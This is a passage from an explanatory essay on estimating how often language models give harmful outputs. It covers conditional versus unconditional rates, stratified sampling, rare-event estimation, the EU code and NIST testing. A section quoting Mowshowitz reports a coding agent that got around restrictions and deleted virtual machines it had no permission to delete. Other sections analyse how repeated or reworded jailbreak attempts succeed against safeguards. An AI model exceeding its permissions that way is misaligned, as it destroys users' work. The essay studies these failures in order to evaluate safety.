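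It is only about 32 replies in a sample of 700,000, few enough for one person to read. In the earlier example, someone could read the 110 flagged replies and find the 10 that are really harmful, which is much less work than confirming that 380,000 are harmless. This removes the false positives but doesn't find the harmful replies the judge missed. Privacy rules may also prevent staff from reading users' conversations.

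#### The same judge on a test of harmful requests

On a test set where 10% of the outputs are harmful, the same mistakes hardly matter:

| | Flagged in traffic, true rate 10 per 100,000 | Flagged on the test, true rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| s = 100%, f = 0.1% | 110 per 100,000 | 10.09% |
| s = 100%, f = 0.2% | 210 per 100,000 | 10.18% |
| s = 90%, f = 0.1% | 109 per 100,000 | 9.09% |

Doubling the false-positive rate almost doubles the flagged rate in traffic but barely changes the test score. Missed harms lower the test score by about a tenth but have almost no effect on the flagged rate in traffic. A developer that validates a judge only on the test set could easily conclude that it is good enough for traffic, where most of its flags would be wrong.

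### Sampling risky requests more heavily

An evaluator can get some of the efficiency of a conditional test and still estimate the unconditional rate. The method is stratified sampling:

1. Use a cheap classifier to sort all traffic into a risky group and an ordinary group.
2. Draw a random sample from each group, taking a larger share of the risky one.
3. Measure the harmful-output rate in each sample.
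4. Multiply each rate by the group's share of traffic, and add the results.

The last step uses the formula for u again, with the classifier's two groups in place of harmful and benign requests. The classifier's errors make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, because the evaluator samples both groups and weights each by its actual size.

For simplicity, suppose that the classifier sorts the chatbot's requests perfectly. The risky group is 1% of traffic and gets harmful answers 5% of the time, and the ordinary group is 99% and gets them 0.02% of the time. An evaluator labels 10,000 answers from each group and finds 500 harmful ones in the first and 2 in the second. The estimate is 1% × 5% + 99% × 0.02% ≈ 70 per 100,000, which is correct. Its variance is:

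variance = (0.01² × 0.05 × 0.95) / 10,000 + (0.99² × 0.0002 × 0.9998) / 10,000

The first term is about 0.05 × 10⁻⁸ and the second about 1.96 × 10⁻⁸, so the ordinary group accounts for 98% of the variance. The standard error is the square root of the sum of the two terms, about 14 per 100,000.

Each of the two harmful answers from the ordinary group therefore adds 9.9 per 100,000 to the estimate, compared with 0.1 for each of the 500 from the risky group. If the judge missed both, the estimate would fall from 70 to 50. By chance, the sample would include neither about one time in seven. If it contained five instead of two, the estimate would be about 100.

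An evaluator looking for harm may be tempted to spend nearly all of the labels on risky requests. The table shows why this is a mistake, for a total of 20,000 labels:

| Labels for risky / ordinary requests | Standard error per 100,000 | Effect of one harmful answer in the ordinary sample |
|---|---|---|
| About 200 / 19,800 (plain random sample) | 19 | +5 |
| 2,700 / 17,300 (close to the best split) | 11 | +6 |
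| 10,000 / 10,000 | 14 | +10 |
| 19,000 / 1,000 | 44 | +99 |

The best split is as precise as a random sample of about 53,000, while the last one is much worse than not stratifying. With the last split, the 1,000 ordinary answers would include nothing harmful about 82% of the time, and the evaluator would report a rate of about 50. If they included any harmful answers, the estimate would jump to about 150 or more.

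The best split depends on the rates in each group, which the evaluator doesn't know beforehand. *Political Discussion is Abundant in Non-political Subreddits* (2021), which used the method to measure how much of Reddit's discussion is political, notes the same difficulty. A small pilot sample can provide rough values, but it may find no harm in the ordinary group. In simulations on online comments, *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) found that the best choices saved up to half of the labelling, while the worst did no better than random sampling.

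Pinterest has used a version of this for more than a year to measure how many views go to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi and Manickavasagam, 2026) describes the system, in which machine learning helps choose each day's sample and a language model labels it. The same sample provides separate rates for different parts of the site and for viewers in different places. Pinterest keeps its rates for sensitive policies confidential, so outsiders can't check how well the system works on them.

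### Events too rare to sample

Some failures are so rare that even a very large sample is unlikely to contain one. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of including it. They suggest skewing the sample towards misbehaviour and then correcting for the bias. Three of the four studies they cite for this idea estimate rare events in different ways.

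#### Rare inputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied very small models with one, two or four layers. They fed the models random sequences of tokens (words and word fragments) and estimated how often each model would output a particular token. They established the true probabilities, which ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. The estimation methods could use only about 65,000 runs, too few for random sampling to find most of these rare outputs even once.

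One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the rare output and gives each a lower weight to reflect how rarely it would occur by chance. The other, activation extrapolation, models the network's internal activity on ordinary inputs and calculates how often that activity would reach the level that produces the output. Importance sampling did better, and both beat random sampling. But extrapolation can work even when nobody can find an input that triggers the failure.

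In a follow-up study, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found more serious problems with the rarest events. They report that importance sampling often finds no triggering input and returns zero, and that the main extrapolation method tends to overestimate because it treats parts of the model's internal activity as independent when they aren't. They also object that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using known true probabilities, which an evaluator of a real system wouldn't have.

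Parulekar and Liu's method divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event can be split into six successive steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. This method was usually the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the older extrapolation method could do better because it tended to overestimate. Someone assessing a catastrophic risk might reasonably prefer the older method for that reason.

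Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied a similar step-by-step method to full-sized models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using only the models' replies and as few as 200 evaluations. But they measured excessive length and repetition, which increase by degrees and so provide natural steps that a judge answering only "harmful" or "harmless" does not. Their prompts were also artificial strings of tokens, and they say the results should not be read as estimates of prevalence in deployment.

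#### Forecasts from the riskiest requests

A model's replies to the same request vary, so a request it refuses at first may get a harmful answer on the thousandth try. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a request gets a harmful answer its elicitation probability. They measure this probability for a few hundred requests and use the highest values to forecast the highest that will appear among many thousands.

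The forecast relies on a regularity in the extreme values. Suppose that among 1,000 requests, the threshold for the top 1% is an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the threshold for the top 0.1% is 10⁻⁴. A tenfold move into the tail has multiplied the exponent by two thirds. The method assumes that this continues:

| Share of requests above the threshold | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 1% (measured) | 10⁻⁶ |
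| 0.1% (measured) | 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.01% (forecast) | 10⁻²·⁶⁷ ≈ 0.2% |
| 0.001% (forecast) | 10⁻¹·⁷⁸ ≈ 1.7% |

The worst of 100,000 requests of the same kind would therefore be expected to produce a harmful answer about 1.7% of the time. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest values, so a few unusual requests can change the forecast.

They tested the method on requests, written by a version of Claude, for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their tests of the worst request, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Most of the tests measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, because that takes much less work than collecting many replies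 and judging them.

The main assumption is that future requests come from the same distribution as the test requests. This assumption would fail if attackers adapted to the model. The method also forecasts the worst request, or the chance of at least one harmful answer, and a developer can't use either as an unconditional rate.

#### Rare answers to a known request

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate elicitation probabilities with fewer samples. They alter the model's internal activity so that it refuses less often, collect replies from the altered model, and weight each reply by how likely the original model was to write it relative to the altered one. Suppose 50 of 500 replies from the altered model are harmful, and the original would have written each of those 50 a thousandth as often. The estimated rate is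 then 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 replies from the original model would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time.

On 313 harmful requests, with five openly available models, this method needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many replies as ordinary sampling to get matching results. The experiment also showed that asking once can greatly understate how many requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once, but to 74% at least once when asked 10,000 times. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share rose from 1.6% to 64%.

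Some of that increase could come from the judge. With 10,000 attempts per request, a false-positive rate of just 0.01% would produce at least one false flag for 63% of requests. The judge seems to have done better than this, because it flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B even after 10,000 attempts. If it was equally accurate on every model, its false-positive rate was at most about 0.002%, so false flags can't explain most of Llama's 74%.

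Small changes in wording had large effects. Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. For the worst of 25 rewordings, none written as a jailbreak, the chance was 19%. Angell and colleagues used results from some of these rewordings to predict the worst case among the others, with good accuracy. But they appear to have split the rewordings at random, so most of the requests in the second group closely resembled requests in the first. The prediction might be less accurate for requests on new subjects.

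The method requires access to the model's weights, which most outsiders don't have. Angell and colleagues also tested it on only 20 benign questions for each of two faults, sycophancy and invented facts, and they chose questions likely to bring out the fault. They leave testing on a realistic sample of benign requests to future work.

Such a sample would connect this research to the unconditional rate, which is the average elicitation probability over all requests. How much the method would help depends on how the risk is spread across requests. A rate of 10 per 100,000 could mean that every request has a 0.01% chance of a harmful answer, in which case a few hundred weighted replies to almost any request would reveal it. It could also mean that one request in 10,000 always gets a harmful answer. The evaluator would then have to find those requests, because collecting more replies to the others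 wouldn't help.

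## Which rate should guide which decision?

The conditional rate is the better guide when one harmful answer could do enormous damage, while the unconditional rate is better when damage adds up over many ordinary conversations. Most decisions involve both kinds of harm, so the decision-maker has to know what each rate leaves out.

### The case for the conditional rate

The argument rests on four claims: a few determined users can cause most of the severe harm, they keep trying until something works, the rate doesn't improve just because benign use grows, and outsiders can reproduce it.

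#### A few determined users

Suppose a service answers a billion requests a week, and 100 of them come from people trying to build a biological weapon. If a new model helps with all 100, its failure rate on a test made up of such requests would be 100%, but the unconditional rate would rise by only 0.01 per 100,000. OpenAI doesn't expect replay to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and these answers would be 50 times rarer.

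The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists "asymmetric impact", in which a small number of actors or events cause disproportionate harm, among the features of large-scale risks. Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

The claim is plausible for weapons and major cyberattacks, but other serious harms don't need a determined user. Anthropic's study of disempowerment filtered out malicious users and still found conversations in which Claude confirmed people's persecution delusions. The claim also supports a narrower test than many in use, because anyone worried about a few dangerous users needs the rate for the requests those users would make. If a benchmark averages weapons requests with insults and questions about drugs, its conditional rate can fall while the model gets worse on weapons.

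#### Repeated attempts

An attacker who needs one answer can ignore a hundred refusals. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a model that fails 1% of the time, 100 attempts give:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

With 500 attempts, success is almost certain (99.3%). Cutting the failure rate to 0.1% reduces the chance over 100 attempts to about 10%.

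The 63% figure assumes that every request has the same 1% chance of working. Requests with different chances of working can also average 1%, and the table shows what happens if an attacker picks one request at random and repeats it 100 times.

| How the 1% average arises | Chance of success within 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| Every request works 1% of the time | 63% |
| One request in ten works 10% of the time, and the others never work | 10% |
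| One request in 100 always works, and the others never work | 1% |

The highest possible figure for someone who only repeats a request is therefore 63%, and real models seem to fall well below it. In the experiment by Angell and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B had given a harmful answer to 74% of requests after 10,000 attempts. If every request had carried the 1.6% risk that a single attempt suggested, 84 attempts would have been enough to reach 74%.

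However, attackers can also reword their requests and learn from refusals, which could raise their chance of success above 63%. In either case, a developer can't calculate the risk from the average and has to measure how often attackers succeed within a stated number of attempts. OpenAI does this when it tests Astra with adaptive attackers.

Repeated attempts also give the developer more chances to notice the attacker. If each failed attempt had a 5% chance of getting the attacker's account closed, an attacker who succeeds on 1% of attempts would have only about a 17% chance of getting an answer before losing the account. Opening new accounts would restore some of the advantage of trying repeatedly.

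An attacker may also need more than one answer to cause severe harm. In *GPT-5.6*, a review of that model's system card, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's argument that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps. If an attack needs five separate answers and the attacker has a 63% chance of getting each, the chance of getting all five is about 10%. That chance is higher if the attacker can do some of the steps without the model.

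#### Growth in benign use

Doubling the benign traffic can halve an unconditional rate even though users receive as many harmful answers as before. The conditional rate doesn't change, so people who track it are less likely to mistake traffic growth for an improvement in safety.

But a developer can solve the same problem by publishing its request and harmful-output counts. Also, the conditional rate is stable only if the test set and judge stay the same, and OpenAI has changed both between system cards.

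#### Reproducibility

Anyone with access to a model can run a public set of harmful requests and check the developer's result, but only the developer can do the same with its production traffic.

Public prompts can end up in training data, though, and a model may then do well on them without being safer on similar requests. Keeping the prompts private reduces that risk but stops outsiders from repeating the test. One solution is for independent evaluators to use their own prompts. Under the European Commission's code, signatories will normally give such evaluators free access to their most capable released models and to the versions with the fewest safeguards. They also agree not to train on the evaluators' tests without permission.

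### The case for the unconditional rate

#### The expected number of harmful outputs

Multiplying the unconditional rate by the number of replies gives the expected number of harmful outputs. At 70 harmful outputs per 100,000 replies, a service that sends ten million replies a day produces about 7,000 harmful ones. A developer can use this number to decide how many reviewers to hire or whether an extra safeguard is worth its cost. To get a number from a conditional rate of 5%, the developer also needs to know how many harmful requests arrive, and the result still leaves out harmful replies to benign requests.

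The count is most useful for harms that add up, such as abusive messages or false claims of completed work, where twice as many outputs do roughly twice the damage. It is a poor measure of weapons risk, because one usable design could outweigh all the day's other failures.

#### Failures without a test

A random sample of conversations includes situations that no test designer imagined. Williams and colleagues' audit would have found calculator hacking this way, even though nobody had written a test for it.

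The sample helps only if someone looks for the problem, which OpenAI didn't do in its trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Old conversations may also not reveal faults that depend on a new ability. Williams and colleagues say that even skewing the sample towards likely failures wouldn't be enough to find these faults, and they recommend other tests.

#### Checks after release

Developers can check a forecast of 50 harmful replies per 100,000 against what happens once people use the model, but a 5% failure rate on a set of hard prompts doesn't provide a comparable prediction to check. If a developer publishes its forecasts and the outcomes, readers can use that record to judge its next forecast. Signatories to the European Commission's code can also use such records, because their decisions about acceptable risk must include a safety margin that accounts for uncertainties such as the "historical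 accuracy of similar assessments."

Replay's record so far is short and mixed. It did no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2, and OpenAI couldn't fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5. The developer also runs the check with its own judge. If the judge makes the same mistakes before and after release, the forecast can match the measured outcome even though both are wrong.

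#### Rare catastrophes, private data and changing users

The strongest reason not to rely on the unconditional rate alone is that it can hide a catastrophic risk. In the weapons example above, a model that always helped would score almost the same as one that always refused, and even a very large sample might not include any of the 100 requests.

Dependence on private data is a problem mainly for outsiders. They can replay public conversations instead, but the estimates are less accurate.

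The unconditional rate also changes when users change their requests in response to the model. Suppose a jailbreak spreads on social media and the harmful share of the chatbot's traffic rises from 1% to 3%. If the model still fails on 5% of harmful requests and 0.02% of benign ones, its unconditional rate rises from 70 to about 170 per 100,000. This increase is misleading as a measure of the model, which fails on each type of request as often as before. But users are receiving more than twice as many harmful replies per 100,000, and the people running the service need to know that.

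### What do commentators and standards bodies recommend?

OpenAI calls replay "a complement to, not a replacement for," adversarial testing. It considers targeted tests better for rare but severe risks, and replay better for the range of problems likely to appear in ordinary traffic. It says replay has already informed some of its deployment decisions.

Mowshowitz gives more weight to ordinary traffic than to hard prompts for most of the content OpenAI forbids. He doesn't much mind that a jailbreak can produce hateful statements, provided such outputs are rare in practice, and he welcomes OpenAI's move towards production rates. He still finds hard prompts useful because a model that can't avoid gore when told to may have a wider problem with control, even though gore doesn't trouble him if the user wants it. This approach uses the unconditional rate to measure harm and the conditional rate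 as a warning sign.

Mowshowitz is much less relaxed about coding agents. In OpenAI's simulated coding traffic, GPT-5.6 Sol got around restrictions in about 0.25% of tasks, in ways that a reasonable user would strongly object to. In one example of serious misbehaviour he quotes, the agent couldn't find three virtual machines it had permission to delete, so it deleted three others and may have destroyed unsaved work. OpenAI calls the number of such cases low and advises users to supervise the agent. Mowshowitz replies that users increasingly don't, and that the true rate may be higher because some never find out what happened. Even at 0.25%, someone who assigns ten tasks a day would run into the problem about once every eight working weeks. A low percentage can therefore be unacceptable when each failure is serious and people use the system often.

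#### The EU code

The European Commission's code requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of each large-scale risk, but they may express the estimate as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, with or without numbers. Its measures on estimating and documenting risk don't prescribe a denominator. The Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had told readers not to expect key performance indicators in the final version.

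The requirements nevertheless point towards both kinds of evidence. Safeguards must withstand adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking, which calls for a conditional test. Signatories must also monitor their models after release, and some risks, according to the code, grow with a model's reach. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises a further rule that the methods for drawing out a model's abilities must match both the capabilities of potential misusers and the expected context of use. A developer that reported only one of the two rates would have trouble showing that it had considered both the misusers and the context.

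#### NIST and other bodies

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tried several kinds of test side by side in a pilot called ARIA. NIST (2025) had AI applications answer fixed prompts, face people trying to break their rules, and help people with realistic tasks. The table gives three applications' scores for validity and reliability, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk:

| | Travel planner | TV guide that avoids spoilers | Meal planner |
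|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Realistic use | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

Each application's overall score is the worst of its three test scores, and each application did worst on a different kind of test. Taking the worst result prevents a good score on one test from hiding a bad score on another, but it gives full weight to the least reliable test. The meal planner's 6.30 comes from a list of only eight prompts, most of them ordinary, such as a request for hamburgers and hot dogs for a vegetarian. The scores also combine annotators' judgements with users' opinions, so they aren't harmful-output rates. NIST cautions against comparing the three applications because their tasks differ.

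ARIA also counts it as a violation when an application withholds information it should give. This stops a model from getting a good score by refusing everything, but it also means that a single violation count mixes harmful answers with over-refusal.

NIST's other recent work leaves evaluators a lot of freedom. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces voluntary draft guidance and says that automated benchmarks can't meet every evaluation objective. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) gives organisations a method for designing assessments around their own goals. International guidance from NAAIMES (2026) covers only automated evaluations. MLCommons does fix a denominator for AILuminate by basing every grade on the model's answers to the benchmark's own hazardous prompts, but that determines only how to read an AILuminate grade.

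### Four decisions

#### Releasing a model with dangerous biological knowledge

The main figure should be a conditional rate for dangerous biology requests alone, measured with skilled attackers and a fixed number of attempts. If 50 people seriously tried to get help with a weapon, and each made 100 independent attempts with a 1% chance of success, about 32 of them would get an answer. If the chance per attempt were 0.01%, each person would have about a 1% chance of succeeding at least once, and the expected number who succeed would fall to about 0.5.

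Showing that the failure rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 attack attempts, none of them successful, by the rule of three (3/N). The attempts would have to resemble those of a capable attacker, because a model that refuses 30,000 crude requests may still fail against more skilled ones.

The developer should run the test with its safeguards on, to estimate what an ordinary customer could obtain, and again with them off, to see what would happen if someone got past the classifiers or stole the model. The European Commission's code requires a similar comparison between the risk with safeguards in place and the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities. OpenAI ran the GPT-5.6 jailbreak tests without its classifiers, so they don't measure how well the whole service resists attack, although Mowshowitz concludes from them that someone determined enough can get through.

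An unconditional rate near zero shouldn't count in favour of release, because the rate would be near zero even if the model helped every attacker. But over-refusal should count, because blocking all biology questions would also block medical researchers. The code encourages methods that reduce biosecurity risks without unduly limiting beneficial biomedical work.

#### Choosing a customer-service model

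A bank choosing a model to answer its customers should give most weight to an unconditional rate measured on its own traffic. Most customers will ask about ordinary matters such as a missing payment, so suppose that only 0.01% of requests are harmful. Model A from the earlier example would rank higher on a test of harmful requests because it is better at refusing them, but it would be the wrong choice for the bank. It would produce about 100 harmful outputs per 100,000 requests, compared with about 21 for Model B.

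The bank should run every candidate model on the same past conversations, as in direct standardisation, and count wrongful refusals separately. It also needs to test how the model behaves when it uses the bank's software, because a model can reply politely and still send money to the wrong account.

*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank screens customer-service agents in simulation before launch. It can run 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes. The simulations caught failed attempts to use tools and a setup that lacked the component for reading the model's tool commands. Tools that would change real records returned synthetic responses, so the simulations couldn't show everything that might go wrong in the live system. Nubank therefore also evaluates agents live and bases deployment decisions on observed customer outcomes.

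A batch of 100 conversations is good for finding common faults. A problem that affects 2% of conversations has an 87% chance of appearing at least once. But 100 clean conversations are consistent with a failure rate of 3%, which would be far too high for a bank.

The bank still needs a conditional test for fraud, because someone trying to get into another customer's account can call repeatedly and may empty it after succeeding once.

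#### Comparing developers publicly

A public ranking should test every model on the same requests, with the same judge and number of attempts. If it instead used each company's unconditional rate on its own traffic, a company whose users rarely ask for anything harmful would look safer than it is. The publisher also has to state whether the ranking compares models alone or complete services with their safeguards.

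The organiser should publish the conditional rate, c, and the benign-request harm rate, b, separately. If one developer's model does better on both, readers can rank the models without agreeing on what share of requests is harmful. If each model does better on one, the organiser can give the crossover, which is the harmful share at which their overall rates are equal. A hospital and a social network may then reasonably choose different models, because their shares of harmful requests may differ. Replaying public conversations would add a standardised rate for everyday use, though older collections contain little of the work that agents now do.

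The organiser should also avoid test cases taken from one model's failures. Mowshowitz says OpenAI's tests for factual errors may be biased in this way because they target places where GPT-5.5 failed, though he thinks the comparison is probably fine. He would like OpenAI and Anthropic to run their detailed tests on each other's models, and ideally on Google's Gemini. Each company could then keep its prompts secret and still give readers a comparison.

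#### Tracking one product over time

For a product that is already in use, the developer should follow the unconditional rate, the number of harmful outputs and the rate on a fixed set of past conversations. Suppose that a company replaces its model at the end of April:

| | April, old model | May, new model |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 10 million | 15 million |
| Unconditional rate in production, per 100,000 | 60 | 50 |
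| Harmful outputs | 6,000 | 7,500 |
| Rate when replaying April's conversations, per 100,000 | 60 | 66 |

The production rate fell by 17%, but the number of harmful outputs rose by 25%, and the new model appeared 10% worse when the same requests were replayed. The rate probably fell because traffic changed. The company might hire more reviewers because the count rose, and investigate the new model because of the replay.

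The company should use the same judge for both months, and relabel the old sample if it changes the judge. Rates also vary from week to week under a single model, so the company should compare the change from April to May with that ordinary variation before attributing the change to the new model. Regularly running a fixed set of attacks would let it detect rare failures that monthly traffic is unlikely to contain.

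### What should a safety report state?

Readers need enough detail to tell which of these decisions a published rate can support. The table shows a minimum report, with hypothetical entries, for the chatbot that gets 100,000 requests a day.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Conditional rate | 5% (50 of 1,000 harmful requests) with one attempt each, and 12% within ten attempts in a separate test |
| Benign-request harm rate | 0.02% (20 of 99,000 benign requests), with 1% of benign requests refused |
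| Unconditional rate | 70 per 100,000 |
| Request mix | One day of production traffic, 1% harmful, with a breakdown by kind of request |
| Unit | Single replies |
| Safeguards | Off; with classifiers on, 30 of the 70 harmful replies would have reached users |
| Judge error | People confirmed all 70 flags and found no harm in 5,000 randomly chosen unflagged replies |
| Severity | 55 minor, 13 moderate and 2 severe |

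The entry for judge error is based on a check that found no missed harms in 5,000 replies, which is consistent with a rate of up to 60 missed harms per 100,000. The true unconditional rate could therefore be nearly twice the published one. Readers can work this out only because the report gives the size of the check.

The European Commission's code already requires signatories to document some of this for regulators, including how they scored each relevant evaluation, their assumptions about how people will use the model, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. Its documentation measure doesn't list a separate harm rate for benign requests. The public may see less, because signatories need only publish summaries of these reports, and only where necessary to assess or reduce the risk.
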